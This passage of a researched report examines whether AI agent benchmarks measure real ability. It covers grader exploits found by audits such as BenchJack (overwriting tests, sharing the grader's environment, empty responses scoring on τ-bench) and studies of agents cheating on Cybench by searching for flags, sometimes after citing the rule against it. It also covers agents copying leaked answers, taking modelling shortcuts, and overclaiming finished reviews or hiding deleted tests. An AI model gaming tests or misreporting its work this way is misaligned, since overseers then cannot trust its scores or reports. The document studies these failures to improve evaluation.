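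The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, who worked on the study, expects gaps like this to close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, a sevenfold difference in time horizon would take 8 to 17 months to close. This assumes that the maintainers' measure improves as fast as the others, which METR could not establish.

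No study has yet repeated METR's design with the models of 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a set of 150 tasks that Lu, Pan and colleagues published in June 2026 (*Introducing FrontierCode*) for Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and listed the conditions a change must meet before they would merge it. Tests check some of these conditions, and a language model checks others. A change that fails any condition scores zero, and other changes score up to 100% depending on their quality.

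One task asks the agent to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, but the change failed because the lines would end up in different places if somebody later altered the function. No test of the program's current behaviour would catch this.

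Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model at the time, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Since no change can score more than 100%, the model must have met all the merging conditions in at least 51.8% of its attempts on the full set. These scores do not show progress since METR's study, because the tasks are different and no maintainer read the individual changes. FrontierCode also lacks a human baseline. If maintainers turn down a third of the fixes their own projects once merged, human developers might score well below 100% on it too.

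Cognition has since revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives a zero to any run in which the agent looked up the solution online, and Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

De Icaza (2026), who maintains the terminal program library SwiftTerm, estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI. He writes that over the past year, AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. This is one person's impression of one project, and contributors may have discarded the worst changes before submitting them, which nobody did for the agents in METR's study.

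## Two audits of what agent benchmarks count as success

Few agent benchmarks have been scrutinized as closely as SWE-bench, but two groups have looked for faults in many benchmarks at once. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and used it to examine whether ten benchmarks measure the abilities their designers intended. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported on a program designed to maximize its scores on eight benchmarks without doing the tasks.

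### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues collected the benchmarks that eight AI companies had used when releasing models between January 2024 and March 2025, and also considered some that had won academic awards. Most of the 78 they found do not test agents. They studied 17 that do, and based the checklist on good practice in those benchmarks, faults others had reported, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist has 43 items in three parts.

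| Part | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | 10 | Can the agent reach the answers? Does anything remain from the previous run? Is there a reference solution that passes? |
| Outcome validity | 20 | Does the grader accept other wordings of the right answer? Can an agent pass by listing every possible answer? |
| Reporting | 13 | Do the designers disclose known faults and estimate their effect? Do they give the score of an agent that does nothing? |

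Zhu and colleagues gave each benchmark one point for every item it satisfied, then averaged the points within each part, leaving out items that did not apply. The average can mislead because one fault may matter more than all the others together. SWE-Lancer, in which agents add features to software and fix bugs, satisfied eight of the ten items on task validity. It failed the other two because agents could overwrite the grader's tests and so score 100% without doing any of the work.

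According to Daniel Kang's post, seven of the ten benchmarks had shortcuts or impossible tasks, seven failed on outcome validity, and eight did not disclose known faults. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of several faults in experiments.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% is possible with no work |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers in the input, but not its shape or its layout in memory | Scores about 31 points too high |
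| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unreliable language-model judge | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites have changed since the designers wrote the grader | Scores 28 points too low |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on some tasks | 38% is possible with no work |

In one WebArena task, the judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey that takes 63 minutes. The OSWorld figure covers only the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser, and 13 of those 46 tasks were broken. The whole benchmark has 369 tasks, so those 13 could lower an agent's overall score by at most 3.5 percentage points.

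Some of the item scores are debatable. For example, SWE-bench Verified got the point for checking its tests, but the reason given is that the tests came from the original projects and the paper mentions no checking. The measured effects are better evidence than the averages because anyone can repeat the experiments.

### How an agent passes τ-bench by doing nothing

Suppose a customer of the simulated airline wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable. A good agent looks up the booking, finds the rule and refuses, so the database should end up unchanged. The task lists no facts that the agent must tell the customer, so the agent's messages always pass their check, and the score depends only on the database.

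| What the agent does | Database check | Message check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket and explains the refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns an empty response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancels the flight and refunds the customer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The grader fails an agent that breaks the rule, but it scores an empty response the same as a correct refusal. An empty response passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) but only 6% of the shop tasks, where most requests require a change to the database.

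The GPT-4o agent passed 35% of the airline tasks, an average of 17.5 tasks. It must have failed at least one or two of the tasks that an empty response passes, presumably by changing a booking it should have left alone. These tasks therefore do test whether an agent gives in to a customer who asks for too much.

An agent with no ability can score 38%, so a score near that is hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues describe the fault as overestimating performance by 38%, which cannot be true of GPT-4o because its whole score was only 35%. GPT-4o may have earned all or none of its passes on the 31 tasks that an empty response fails, so its success rate on those tasks could be anything from 0 to 56%. Publishing a separate pass rate for them would remove this uncertainty without any new runs.

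Pass^8 is meant to reward reliability, but it favours the empty response even more than the pass rate does. An agent that always returns nothing gets the same result on a task every time, so its pass^8 is also 38%, while an agent whose results vary has a pass^8 below its pass rate.

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that prints the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. The extra passes came from tasks that require giving the customer a fact, such as a number, without changing the database. The grader only searches for the fact in the agent's messages, so the agent passes however much irrelevant text it prints.

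### What has changed in τ-bench

Later versions of τ-bench have corrected many of its tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports that one of these versions, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Those 29 include all seven tasks where Cao had separately found that the airline's policy allows more than one reasonable reading.

One of these tasks depends on a clause about compensating a customer "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents took this to mean that they should pay nothing unless they had changed or cancelled something, but the expected answer was to pay. Three models tried the task four times each and never passed. Those 12 failures are not evidence that the models cannot follow a policy.

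The maintainers fixed the seven tasks by rewriting the customers' instructions or the expected answers, but did not change the policy. Two of the tasks depend on whether a customer may upgrade a basic economy ticket to change the flight, and the policy is unclear on this. The expected answer is now yes in one task and no in the other. Cao argues that adding one clarifying sentence to the policy would have been better, because the same ambiguity can affect any new task.

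*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the grader on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench and found that an agent that does nothing still gets full marks on 23 of them, all in the airline set, because the database is supposed to stay unchanged. One more airline task should also leave the database unchanged, but it requires the agent to give the customer a particular piece of information, so doing nothing fails. The 23 tasks could have a similar requirement, such as telling the customer which rule prevents a refund. The grader would then need to do more than search for a phrase, because an agent that printed everything would pass that check.

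### What happened when a benchmark's designers used the checklist

Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications with known weaknesses. For one type of attack, the grader searched a log for signs of the attack but did not check that it had worked, which had raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. For another type, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that they suspected a bug. Zhu and colleagues found that agents could trigger the grader directly, without attacking the application, and fixing this lowered success rates by 10 points. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that the changes improved the benchmark.

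A correction of more than 30 points could change how dangerous these agents seem. But Zhu already knew CVE-Bench well from helping to build it, so the case does not show how much designers would find using only the checklist.

Where designers cannot remove a fault, the checklist has them estimate its effect. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this on BIRD, in which agents turn questions into database queries. In a sample of 500 tasks, 11.65% of the reference answers were wrong. They estimate an agent's true success rate as

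true rate = e + (1 − 2e) × observed rate

where e is the share of wrong reference answers. The leading system's observed rate of 74.9% becomes 69.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66.8% to 71.4%, and its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th.

The wide range of ranks is a useful warning, but the formula is doubtful. It assumes that a wrong reference answer makes the grader reverse its verdict on good and bad answers equally often. An agent that submitted nothing would have an observed rate of 0, yet the formula would give it a true rate of 11.65%. A wrong reference answer is more likely to make a good query fail than a bad one pass, because the bad query would have to produce the same wrong result as the reference.

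### The Berkeley audit

Zhu and colleagues mostly looked for faults that distort the scores of ordinary agents, while the Berkeley team looked for faults that a system could use to get a high score. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team's program, without solving any of the tasks, scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of the eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

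*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's auditing program, BenchJack, and a further audit of ten benchmarks. BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first reads the benchmark's code to find where the grader handles anything the system under test can affect. It then searches for known kinds of fault, and finally builds and refines a way to get the highest score. The attempt must go through the benchmark's official procedure and may use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

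BenchJack got nearly full scores on nine of the ten benchmarks and found 219 faults. Wang and colleagues sort the faults into eight kinds. The table shows for how many benchmarks each kind was a main cause of the high score. Four benchmarks had two main causes.

| Kind of fault | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| The grader trusts results that the agent can influence | 4 |
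| The answers are within the agent's reach | 2 |
| The grader runs what the agent submits without adequate protection | 2 |
| The grader accepts loose text matches | 1 |
| The grader's rules leave out part of the task | 1 |
| The submission can sway a language-model judge | 0 |
| The agent has permissions it does not need | 0 |

Most of the 219 faults affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of faults is a poor guide to how easily a system could inflate its score. Thirty faults in separate tasks may reduce a benchmark's accuracy by only a few points, whereas a single fault in the shared grading system can give full marks to an agent that did nothing useful.

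### What the high scores prove

The Berkeley results prove that an agent can score very high on these benchmarks without the abilities they are meant to test. One example per benchmark is enough to prove this, and the rules on what BenchJack could use make the examples realistic.

BenchJack's findings do not prove that any company obtained its published scores by exploiting the grader. BenchJack reads the grader's code to look for weaknesses, while a model in an ordinary test usually tries to do the task it is given. The published scores are also evidence against wholesale cheating. A method that works on every task would produce a score near 100%, not 60% with most of the failures on the hardest tasks.

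Narrower shortcuts could still account for part of a score. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, which had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' records of past changes. Its score would have been about 61% if it had failed all of those tasks, though it might have solved some of them without copying. Detecting this copying requires examining what the model did in each run, not just its score.

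### Repairs

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each of the ten benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped almost all of the original attempts, but BenchJack usually found new ones that worked. Only four of the ten repairs cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. The benchmarks that resisted best kept the agent well separated from the grader and used fixed scoring rules. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. If an agent can alter the environment where the grader runs, blocking one kind of alteration leaves others, so the designers have to move the grader out of that environment.

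Further rounds of repair worked better on the four stronger benchmarks, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, BenchJack could get a false pass on fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and on none in WebArena and OSWorld. Another program or a more capable model might still get false passes where BenchJack found none. This measure also does not test whether the repaired graders still accept correct work.

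*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks and led to version 2.1. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the time, memory or other resources were too limited. Some tasks had more than one fault. One test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, but the instructions did not mention this, so the benchmark's maintainers added the requirement to the instructions.

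These repairs mostly help agents that do the work. Among the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues ran on both versions, the typical relation was

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

so an agent that had scored 60% would score about 64.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold gained over 7 points more than this formula predicts, and rose three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy, probably because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones that they would have failed anyway.

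None of the three categories covers an agent that can interfere with the grader, so version 2.1 does not address the Berkeley audit. Checking tasks individually can miss a fault in the system that grades all of them. The maintainers had tested version 2.0 for ways to cheat before releasing it, but BenchJack still got a nearly full score on Terminal-Bench.

### Where the two audits agree and differ

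The checklist mainly tests whether a benchmark measures an ability, while the Berkeley audit tests whether a system seeking a high score can exploit the benchmark. They overlap, since the checklist includes items on keeping agents away from the answers, and the SWE-Lancer result would have fitted well in the Berkeley audit. But five benchmarks that both teams examined show how much their results can differ.

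| Benchmark | Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Berkeley team, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests miss some wrong changes, but the grading process is secure | Nearly full score |
| MLE-bench | No shortcuts found | Nearly full score |
| GAIA | No shortcuts found | About 98% |
| WebArena | Scores up to 5.2 points too high | Nearly full score |
| OSWorld | Scores on Chrome tasks 28 points too low | 73% in April, at least 90% in May |

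The two audits disagree most seriously over SWE-bench Verified. Zhu and colleagues gave it the points for security because agents could not reach the reference answers. The Berkeley team found that an agent does not need the answers if it can influence the results the grader reads. People working through a list tend to find the faults on it, whereas a program that has to produce a high score may find one that nobody had listed.

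The results for OSWorld are compatible because the same benchmark can underestimate an honest agent and overestimate a dishonest one. Outdated websites made the grader reject correct work by ordinary agents, while weaknesses elsewhere let BenchJack pass without doing the work.

A benchmark can also resist interference and still fail to measure ability. An agent that earns credit in τ-bench by returning an empty response has not tampered with anything or seen an answer, so making the airline's database more secure would not change its score.

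### Cheap controls

An agent that does nothing, often called a null agent, shows what score is possible with no ability. Running one costs almost nothing because it needs no language model, yet nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had published no result for a null agent or any other trivial one. The exception was GAIA, whose designers reported how well a search engine did.

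Zhang and colleagues used a wider set of controls to find out which graders they could trust. A control is an attempt whose correct verdict the researcher knows in advance.

| Control | Correct verdict | What Zhang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| An empty attempt | Fail | 23 τ²-bench tasks passed it |
| The reference solution with a step missing or a detail slightly wrong | Fail | 33 other τ²-bench tasks passed at least one such attempt |
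| The reference solution plus a harmless extra step | Pass | No τ²-bench task failed it |
| The same answer, graded twice | The same both times | A language-model judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks in MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use |

The slightly wrong attempts are particularly useful because they resemble a real agent's mistakes. On the 33 tasks where the grader accepted at least one of these attempts, it rejected only 53% of them on average. An agent that books the right flight but gets one detail wrong could pass such a task about half the time, and testing with a null agent would not reveal this.

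A task's reference solution should pass, but when it fails, the cause may be the evaluators' set-up rather than the benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution failed on 22 of 66 tasks. They attributed the failures to their own set-up, not to the benchmark, and excluded those tasks. Without this check, a team might blame agents for failing tasks that were impossible to pass on its machines.

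A grader can pass all these controls and still be insecure. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues found that 138 of the 140 tasks they tried consistently rejected both an empty attempt and a damaged version of the original fix, yet BenchJack got a nearly full score on the benchmark. Designers also need to run an agent that tries to get the score by any available means. Wang and colleagues include such a test in their checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, and have released a version of BenchJack that runs inside ordinary coding agents.

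People still need to check the results of automated audits. The one that Buchanan and colleagues used on Terminal-Bench had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, measured against the 28 tasks that the maintainers repaired. That means the audit correctly flagged 20 of those tasks, missed the other 8, and flagged 15 tasks that did not need repair.

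## What reading the transcripts shows

The Berkeley audit showed that a system can get nearly full marks on many benchmarks without doing the tasks. To find out how often ordinary agents take shortcuts, researchers have to read the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues, who call this log analysis, argued in May 2026 that agent evaluations are not credible without it. The analysis covers the instructions and tools the agent started with, each step it took, what it submitted, and how the grader scored it.

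### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

Transcripts have shown that some benchmark scores were too high and others too low. Some agents that had to answer factual questions by searching the web came across the benchmark's dataset in a public repository. They noted that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and copied the answers, which the grader accepted because they were correct. On a cybersecurity benchmark, the standard scaffold lacked some software packages. Researchers at Transluce, which makes tools for searching transcripts, installed them, and performance rose by 10%.

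Kirgis and colleagues also examined runs of 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those where the more capable agents did relatively worse, since this suggests the expected answer may be wrong. They then used two language models to review failed runs against the airline's policy and the expected answer, and checked each task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

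Leaving out these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 (the chance of succeeding five times out of five) from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that pass^5 was about 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass consistently would roughly double the average, even if the tasks were sound but very hard. The increase is therefore evidence that the benchmark understated the agents' ability only if the excluded tasks were faulty. The later corrections in τ³-bench suggest that many of them were.

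Agents with similar scores also behaved differently in the transcripts. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline would care about this difference, because a failed booking usually costs it less than giving in to every customer who insists.

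### How often agents cheated on security tasks

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag puzzles. An agent has to break into a program or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag, and it passes if it submits the right one. The puzzles came from past competitions, so solutions were available online, and the agents could search the web.

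Each model attempted each task three times, with different instructions each time. One version had no instruction about cheating. The standard version told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the flag or a solution. The severe version listed forbidden actions and warned that the agent would automatically fail if it took any of them. This gave 22 × 23 × 3 = 1,518 runs.

The researchers audited every run in four stages. A language model read the transcript, and a program searched it for suspicious patterns. Where the two results differed, the model reviewed the transcript again, and a person settled the remaining cases. They counted a run as cheating if the agent searched the web for a solution to that particular puzzle or looked for the answer in the files of the test environment. Researching a general technique did not count. They left out 23 runs because one model,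 Grok 4.20, mostly stopped without doing anything under the standard instruction.

With no instruction, the agents passed 210 of 506 runs, and 132 of those passes showed no sign of cheating:

pass rate = 210 / 506 = 41.5%

solve rate = 132 / 506 = 26.1%

The other 78 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 cheated at least once, and DeepSeek-R1 did not pass any tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 19 out of 23, but only 8 of Claude Opus 4.8's passes were clean, compared with 15 of GPT-5.5's.

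| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

The solve rate is a poor measure of what the models could have done honestly, though Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the 41.5% pass rate and the 26.1% solve rate to cheating. A model that looks up a solution might have solved the puzzle anyway, and an agent that searches, finds nothing and then does the work also loses credit. With the standard instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20 tasks without cheating, so its earlier count of 8 was far too low. The average solve rate rose to 36.0%, which suggests that the original pass rate overstated legitimate ability by perhaps 6 points rather than 15.

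The instructions reduced cheating, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating under the severe version. Runs with web searches for solutions fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent looked through the test environment's files rose from 15 to 20. Seven models looked through these files only under the severe instruction. In seven runs, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

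Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, and the researchers estimate that chance alone could change a model's results by about four of the 23 tasks. The results are therefore better evidence about the models as a group than about any one model.

Removing the answers from the environment stops agents from cheating successfully, but they still try. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding agents problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems. The scores don't distinguish an agent that spent its time looking for a leaked answer from one that tried to solve the problem and failed.

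### Why earlier audits found so little cheating

Two earlier audits of Cybench runs had suggested that cheating was rare. The American standards agency NIST found it in about 0.3% of logs, and a study called Meerkat found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%).

These percentages have different denominators, but that explains little of the gap. Without an instruction, 78 of the 506 runs in the 2026 study passed and involved cheating. That is 15.4% of all runs, compared with NIST's 0.3%, and 37.1% of passes, compared with Meerkat's 3.4%.

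A broader definition explains some of the remaining difference. Meerkat looked only at successful runs and mainly counted agents that had found a published solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the puzzle or its competition, even if it found nothing useful. They also counted attempts to find the answer in the test environment, and they tested more models.

They suggest that earlier evaluations may already have included instructions against cheating. Their results fit this explanation, since only 5.9% of passes under the severe instruction involved cheating, not far from 3.4%. Applying the older definitions to the new transcripts would show how much each difference matters. The AI Security Institute found that every model it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least once.

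### From an available shortcut to a misleading score

An attempt to cheat does not always affect the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing method, HackDetect, that follows a shortcut through three steps. The test set-up must make the shortcut available (expose), the agent must use it (exploit), and the grader must credit the result as if the agent had shown the intended ability (mislead).

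For example, one task asks for an efficient way to sort a list, and the best answer is public knowledge. The agent submitted the published design with no sign of having worked it out, and received full marks. All three steps are present, although the agent broke no rule. In other cases, a step is missing.

| What happened | Is the score misleading? |
|---|---|
| The agent read a hidden file but did not use it | No |
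| The agent copied hidden answers but got no credit for them | No |
| The agent submitted an empty file and got full marks | Yes |

The last case is misleading even though the agent did not exploit the grader. A test has what Shao and colleagues call protocol validity if an agent cannot succeed under its rules and set-up without the intended ability. All such misleading cases lack this property. It covers both the task and the grader, so it overlaps with task validity and outcome validity. But a benchmark with protocol validity could still mark good work as a failure.

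HackDetect first picks out the parts of a transcript where a shortcut may have been available. A language model then judges each part against the task's rules, citing evidence for each step. Further checks confirm that the cited evidence exists and that the grader gave credit. On 53 hand-labelled runs, HackDetect found 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from a source and wrongly flagged 2 others, so it is more likely to miss a misleading score than to wrongly flag a valid one.

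The size of the effect is the difference between two scores:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. Frontier Science, a benchmark of research questions, provides an example. The questions come from published papers, and agents often found the paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source averaged 0.850, while the others averaged 0.403, so

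G = 0.850 − 0.403 = 0.447

More than half of the higher score may therefore reflect access to the paper. However, an agent that finds the right paper may also be better at answering the question, in which case the gap overstates the effect of copying. An experiment on another benchmark avoids this problem. The order of the data revealed part of the answer, and using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, so G was 0.621. Across the five cases with a usable comparison, G ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. All five had known faults, so the range does not show how inflated benchmark scores are in general.

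Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (suspicious runs only) | 106 | 21.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro (suspicious runs only) | 130 | 10.8% |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 9.5% |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% |

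In all, 431 runs (18%) had misleading scores, and 331 of those came from Frontier Science. Outside that benchmark, the share was 5.3%. The 67.0% for Frontier Science covers only the 494 of its 960 runs that passed. For five benchmarks, including the two versions of SWE-bench in the table, the researchers audited only runs that already looked suspicious, so those percentages are probably higher than the true rates. The results are good evidence that the problem varies greatly between benchmarks, but they give only a poor estimate of how common it is overall.

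### Asking agents to judge their own validity

If agents take shortcuts because they don't notice anything wrong, asking them to check their own methods might help. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three kinds of data-analysis task, each with a planted shortcut that the agent was free to ignore.

In one kind of task, the agent must predict a number for each record, and each record comes from a source, such as a user or a device. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a source's usual value instead of learning how the number depends on the other data. This raises its score on the public test but does not help on a hidden test with new sources. In another kind, the labels are random coin flips, so there is nothing to learn, and an honest agent should report that.

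Two language models judged runs by seven agents and, on average, classified 57.1% of the runs as taking the shortcut. The rate was 60.2% with the basic instructions and 54.0% with a rule that warned against such methods. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop.

In a further experiment, agents had to label each of their own analyses as valid or invalid and justify the label before submitting. They took the shortcut in 35 of 63 runs (55.6%) without this step and 40 of 71 (56.3%) with it. These rates show no sign of a benefit, but there were too few runs to reliably detect a change of 15 percentage points in either direction.

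Failing to notice the problem does not seem to be the main cause. Six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned their method in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classified as taking it. Asking an agent to look for problems does little to help if it already recognises one and carries on.

Instructions worked much better in the cybersecurity study, possibly because the instruction explicitly forbids searching for a published solution, and an agent can easily tell whether it is doing that. In BaitBench, the shortcut is a way of modelling the data, and an agent may describe it as a successful strategy. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

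### Correct work that graders rejected

Transcripts can reveal wrongly scored failures as well as cheating. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 failures recorded by five benchmarks for agents that browse websites or operate desktop programs. They found that 23 of these (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) were scored wrongly. In 16, the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was impossible or something in the environment prevented the agent from finishing it.

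| Benchmark | Failures examined | Grader wrong | Task broken | Total share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the grader marked the run as a failure. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant tried a search engine that was not working, then another that required proof that the user was human. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery.

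Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and its 40 failures contain errors at these rates. About 4.3 of them would be successes that the grader rejected, and about 1.9 would be broken tasks that should not count. The corrected pass rate would be

(60 + 4.3) / (100 − 1.9) = 65.5%

The correction could differ a lot between benchmarks, and the samples of 23 to 57 runs are too small to measure it well for each one. The researchers also sampled only failures, so they could not find runs that passed but should have failed. An agent's corrected score might therefore be higher or lower than its published one.

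To reach their verdicts, Dong and colleagues had two language models independently review each of the 150 runs. The models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure in 74 of them. Two groups of people then reviewed those 74 runs, along with 30 on which the models had agreed. They could call a result unclear if the task was too vague to judge or the record lacked the evidence, and they did so for five runs.

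People who build benchmarks also tend to blame the agent when a run fails. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in the graders for a set of programming tasks, 24 of which made the grader reject correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had first thought the model was wrong. One useful warning sign was that several independently written programs agreed with one another but not with the reference answer. Checking for this takes little extra work because it uses existing runs.

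In specialised subjects, only an expert may be able to recognise correct work. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, the people who contributed each task read three runs by GPT-6 Astra and explained why it had failed. Other reviewers then checked these explanations against the transcripts and found correct results that had been scored as failures, which lowered the measured pass rate.

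### What agents report about their own work

Reading an agent's final report is much quicker than reading its transcript. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such reports are reliable. In their benchmark, OverclaimBench, agents review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. The files contain planted defects, and the agents are told to explain how they scoped their review.

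The researchers used records of each agent's actions to determine which files it had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent received even one line that appeared nowhere else, so an agent could skip most of a file without losing credit. Each model could handle the text of all the files at once, so no agent had to leave files out for lack of room. A language model then compared each agent's report with the list of files it had not opened.

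Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because it either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
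| It left files unopened and reported this | 152 | 76.8% |
| It left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| It left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as those that opened every file. Agents that admitted leaving files out missed the most, but their admission lets a user know to check the remaining files, which a false claim of completeness gives them no reason to do.

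Dividing the work among agents did not solve the problem. In a separate experiment with six models, some agents had to hand parts of the review to other agents. These agents were more likely to open every file, but when they left some unopened, their reports were misleading in 83% to 100% of those runs, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, whether or not the agent did the work, but they did not test this. They also warn against applying their rates to all agent work. They designed the five review tasks to be demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims.

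Evidence from ordinary use suggests that serious cases are much less common. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), Transluce reports severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, the agent reported converting a set of tests, although it had deleted one it could not get to work. The 2% covers only severe cases, while OverclaimBench counts any undisclosed gap, so the figures are not directly comparable.

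Even occasional false reports take time to sort out. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) examined conversations in which coding agents admitted to misreporting, and found that dealing with the problem took 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes on average. The agents most often overstated their success, which a grader that relies on the agent's own account would reward.

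### What transcripts cannot settle

The cybersecurity study produced about 168,000 messages, which would take one person about 470 hours to read at ten seconds each. Language models can do most of the reading, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that this costs less than running more trials, because a judge needs to read each transcript only a few times. They also think that looking for a particular behaviour in a transcript is easier than doing the task. This partly answers the objection that unreliable models cannot judge other unreliable models, but the judges still make mistakes.

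In the cybersecurity study, the judge missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added a pattern search and human review. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5 flagged 35 airline tasks as faulty, but the researchers agreed about only 23. Judges may also do worse on more subjective questions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that automated judges agreed with people less about how well an agent had worked than about whether it had succeeded, and attributes this to the process being more subjective to judge.

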